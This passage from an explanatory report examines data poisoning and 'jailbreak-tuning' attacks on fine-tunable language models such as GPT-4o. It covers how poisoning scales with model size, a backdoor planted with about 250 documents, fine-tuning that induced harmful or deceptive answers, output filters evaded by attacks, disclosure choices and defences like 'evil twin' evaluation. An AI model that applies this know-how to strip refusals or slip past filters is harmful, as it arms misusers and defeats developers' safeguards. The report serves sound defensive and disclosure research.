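A positive β₃ would mean that size matters less at lower poisoning rates. After one epoch, β₃ was positive and significant for harmful answers (0.074) and political bias (0.048). By the end, it had fallen to 0.003 for harmful answers and to −0.064 for political bias, and the negative value would mean that size matters more at lower rates. For the code backdoor, it was never significant. The researchers concluded that the effect of size probably does not depend on the poisoning rate, but they called the analysis exploratory. The positive results after one epoch deserve some weight,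 because developers often train on their main text only about once.

### Number of examples or share of the data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a result that might seem to contradict the FAR AI study. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Larger models normally train on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training at every size.

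The finding that larger models learn from poison faster doesn't necessarily mean that they need fewer poisoned documents. The FAR AI team kept the amount of clean data constant and measured how much each model learned, while Souly and colleagues increased the clean data with model size and measured how much poison an attacker would need. Souly and colleagues consider the results consistent, since larger models learn more readily, which could make up for the greater dilution of the poison.

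Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this argument works only if clean data dilutes the poison, and their own tests suggest that it hardly does. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. If dilution is negligible, a constant number of poisoned documents implies that model size made little difference to this backdoor in either direction. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the FAR AI result, but it doesn't give it much support. Its fine-tuning tests can't settle the matter because they didn't systematically compare models of different sizes.

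The result makes the 0.5 percent limit look less serious. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the dataset, an attacker might do similar damage by mixing the 25 harmful examples from a 0.5 percent poisoned dataset into a much larger one.

### Other comparisons of model size

Before the FAR AI study, evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning was thin and mixed. In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions. According to Bowen and colleagues, poisoning made the 770-million-parameter version misclassify negative texts as positive 40 percent of the time, and the 3-billion and 11-billion versions nearly always. But when the poison was meant to make the models' output useless, the 11-billion version was the least affected. The experiment could not settle the question because it covered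 only three sizes from one series and included no statistical analysis.

Later studies have mostly used other kinds of poison or poisoned an earlier stage of training, so they test the general idea rather than replicate the experiment. *Winter Soldier* (2025) poisoned the initial training of models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found the larger ones more sensitive. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted comments shifted a model's preference between two named entities, in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before instruction tuning (the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), the shift was about the same at every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of it and the two largest less than 15 percent. Larger models may be better at unlearning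 some kinds of poison when clean training follows. The FAR AI experiment did not test this, because it scored its models without any clean training afterwards.

All of these models are small by current standards. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, included models with far more than 72 billion parameters, but they studied a related effect rather than poisoning at low rates. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters entirely on insecure code, then tested whether the models gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. A second experiment with reckless medical advice gave a correlation of 0.90.

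Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from insecure code only in models above about 200 billion parameters, though they had to rely on an outside estimate for GPT-4o's size. This supports the worry about very large models but differs from the gradual rise in the FAR AI data. They also cite a study of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less affected, but the result was not statistically significant.

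## Disclosure, defences and access to fine-tuning

In October 2024, any developer with a paid OpenAI account could fine-tune GPT-4o, and OpenAI's checks did not stop jailbreak-tuning. The FAR AI researchers therefore had to decide how much of their attack to make public.

### What the researchers released

The researchers published the idea of jailbreak-tuning, the poisoning rates, the results and much of their code. They withheld the jailbreak-tuning datasets, the exact prompts and the fine-tuned models. They were less worried about the ordinary harmful data. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, they explained that two of their three harmful datasets were already public, and they judged the third, slanted commentary on Joe Biden, no more toxic than what people see in mainstream media.

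The researchers initially withheld their prompts but announced that they would release prompt templates on 1 December 2024, about a month after their blog post, so that others could work on defences. Until then, AI companies and researchers could email them for details. The team later released a public toolkit for testing fine-tunable models.

In their disclosure statement, the researchers did not say whether they had told OpenAI before publishing, or whether the company had replied. An invitation to write in leaves the company to make first contact. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, had told OpenAI about their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo before publishing it. A month is also short by the standards of software security, where researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

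*No, of Course I Can!*, by a team that included Abhay Puri and Jason Stanley of the software company ServiceNow, describes a different fine-tuning attack, which succeeded 57 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 72 percent against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the team a $2,000 bounty for reporting the attack, and Anthropic acknowledged it as a vulnerability. Both companies evidently regarded it as a flaw in their own products, and not just as misuse by a customer.

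### Whether to publish

The FAR AI researchers acknowledged that a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct their method from the paper. They thought the attacker would gain little, because he could fine-tune an open-weight model such as Llama-3.1 405B instead, or do without AI altogether. In their view, this risk was smaller than the benefit of prompting companies to build better defences and test their models more carefully before offering fine-tuning. They called the work "mandatory and urgent" because a later model might help someone make biological weapons as readily as GPT-4o helped with illegal drugs.

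The argument about open-weight models holds only while the closed models that customers can fine-tune are not much more capable than the open ones. The researchers recognised this and limited their claim to the capabilities of the time. But in 2025 the same team used jailbreak-tuning on GPT-4.1 and on models from Google and Anthropic, so an attacker who learned the method in 2024 could have used it on newer models too. This also counts in favour of publishing, since telling only OpenAI would not have warned the other companies.

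Since the team devised and ran the attack in a day, other people could probably have found it just as easily, so keeping the general idea secret would have offered little protection. The case for releasing the templates is weaker. Many of the people who would misuse them may be unable to do what an experienced researcher can do in a day, and defenders could already get the details by email. The researchers also did not make the release date depend on whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

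### Assuming that refusals will fail

In the October paper, the researchers asked leading companies to red-team their fine-tuning services (attack them deliberately to find weaknesses) before opening them to the public. They wanted these tests to include jailbreak-tuning.

In February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported in *Illusory Safety* that jailbreak-tuning had removed nearly all refusals from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They called for "evil twin" evaluation of every fine-tunable model, open or closed. The developer would test the model before and after adding safeguards and try a wide range of attacks, including fine-tuning. It would then assess the risks assuming that the model will help with any request as well as it can.

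In an evil twin evaluation, a developer assesses how much a criminal could do with a version of a new model that never refuses. The developer ignores the original model's refusal rate, even if it refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the version that never refuses would be little more use than a search engine, the developer can release the model even though its safeguards are weak. If that version would make serious attacks much easier, the model's high refusal rate is not a reason to release it.

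Murphy and colleagues worried about risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel protected. A company that trusts its model's refusals may release something it would otherwise have held back.

Making a realistic evil twin takes some care. One R1 model had a harmfulness score above 93 percent and refused only 1.7 percent of requests, which looked like the team's best result. When the researchers read its output, they found that the training had eliminated its reasoning and made its answers much worse. A developer that tested only this version would have underestimated what a more careful attacker could achieve.

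OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered.

A company with a closed model might reasonably object that the standard is too strict, because refusals are only one of its protections. It can also filter answers, suspend accounts and withdraw a fine-tuned model. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning, it said that it monitored how customers used the resulting models. Murphy and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a fine-tunable model against sophisticated attacks. That is true, but a company can reduce a risk without eliminating it, and an assessment that ignores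 every other protection will overstate the danger. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have no such control after release.

### Filtering the answers

Murphy and colleagues also conceded that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the closed models against the attacks in the study.

A filter could succeed where OpenAI's test after training failed, because it checks the answers the model gives to actual users. It looks for dangerous content in those answers, so it doesn't have to identify the jailbreak the attacker used. The researchers urged companies to add filters and complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend their fine-tunable models.

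GPT-4o's low refusal rate is strong evidence that the model's own training and OpenAI's checks in 2024 were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that a company can't offer fine-tuning safely, because the team had not yet faced an obvious defence.

However, better attacks can get past filters. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues had already produced a version of GPT-4 that evaded automatic classifiers, and the attack in *No, of Course I Can!* also produced harmful answers that output filters missed. That paper also examines a defence in which the original, safety-trained model writes the first few tokens of every answer. This blocks many fine-tuning attacks, because they mainly change how an answer begins. The paper then presents an attack that this defence did not stop.

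Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that checking training examples or answers one at a time has basic limits, because each may look harmless by itself. A provider can instead look for patterns across a whole dataset or a customer's history, but that is harder, and customers may not welcome the scrutiny.

Another approach is to protect refusals during training. A company that runs a fine-tuning service controls the training process, so it could try to preserve the parts of the network that support refusal while the model learns the customer's task. It could start with the layers that *RefusalGuard* found to be worst damaged. This could also help where screening can't. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* confirmed that benign examples can weaken refusals too, and even a perfect filter for harmful training data would let those examples through.

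Murphy and colleagues hoped that researchers might eventually make open-weight models resistant as well. They mentioned "self-destructing" models, which would stop working properly if someone tried to fine-tune them, and methods that would prevent a model from learning certain tasks. Either approach would keep some advantages of open weights, such as privacy and running a model on one's own device. They warned that neither was certain to succeed.

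### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that the FAR AI team attacked. According to its published schedule, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

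Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. These include the exact version of GPT-4o that the FAR AI team fine-tuned, so other researchers will no longer be able to repeat the experiment through OpenAI's standard service.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages do not mention safety. On OpenAI's forum, a customer posting under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*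 guessed that the company wanted to save money.

There is no evidence that the FAR AI study influenced the decision, which came about 18 months later. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been responding urgently to a security problem either. It gave active customers another eight months, although its policy on retiring models allows shorter notice when safety requires it. It also decided who could stay by how recently they had used the service, which has little to do with how dangerous they might be. Safety may still have played some part, since companies don't always give all their reasons, but OpenAI's stated reason is enough to explain the decision.

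### What customers and researchers lose

Many organisations found fine-tuning useful. In 2024 OpenAI reported that thousands of them had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the service opened. When it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it gave the example of Cosine, a company whose fine-tuned model solved 43.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which was the best result at the time. Another company, Distyl, came first on a test of writing database queries, with 71.83 percent. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the service, so a typical customer probably gained less.

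In the same announcement, OpenAI told developers that a few dozen examples could produce strong results. The smallest poisoned datasets in the FAR AI study contained 25 harmful examples. Fine-tuning attracts customers because a little data can change a model's behaviour considerably, and poisoning needs few harmful examples for the same reason. A provider that made its models much harder to change would protect their safeguards but make the service less useful.

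Outside researchers also benefited from access to fine-tuning. The FAR AI team could study GPT-4o's safeguards because it could buy the same access as any other customer, and it spent an estimated $12,000 on fees. Halawi and colleagues, and later Schreiber and Goldstein, also fine-tuned OpenAI's models. Closing the service will make the attack harder to carry out, but it will also make it harder for independent researchers to find out whether OpenAI's newest models have the same weakness, because they will generally need the cooperation of OpenAI or of a company that hosts its models.

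### Where fine-tuning remains available

Google Cloud opened two kinds of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash as public previews in June 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, trains a model on example answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning rewards it for good answers. On 20 November, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. That announcement lists features and regions but contains nothing about screening training data. FAR AI found no moderation on Google's fine-tuning service in its 2025 tests, so a new test would be worthwhile.

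Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and has its own timetable for retiring them. A Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September 2026 and use the fine-tuned models until 31 March 2027. Some fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o may therefore remain in use for more than two months after OpenAI retires the model from its own API. In May 2026 Microsoft also listed reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 as generally available, but restricted who could use it.

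Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning for only a few of Anthropic's models. In July 2026 its list of models available for fine-tuning still included Claude 3 Haiku, which FAR AI had attacked, but most of the models listed were Amazon's own. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for models launched since 7 September 2026, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters its notice period, usually the six months before retirement.

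These timetables don't apply to open-weight models. Some companies offer fine-tuning of these models as a service, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. But anyone with suitable hardware can also fine-tune them privately and leave out any filter on the answers. A developer that later discovers its model is more dangerous than it thought can't recall the copies.

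Gomes had warned that restricting the release of weights leaves fine-tuning services open to attackers. If those services were closed, someone who could no longer fine-tune GPT-4o could turn to an open-weight model. The FAR AI researchers made this point when they argued that publishing their attack would do little harm.

Murphy and colleagues wanted companies and governments to agree on the level of capability at which a model's harmful uses would outweigh its beneficial ones, and to do so before anyone released such a model. They did not propose who should set this threshold or how to measure it.
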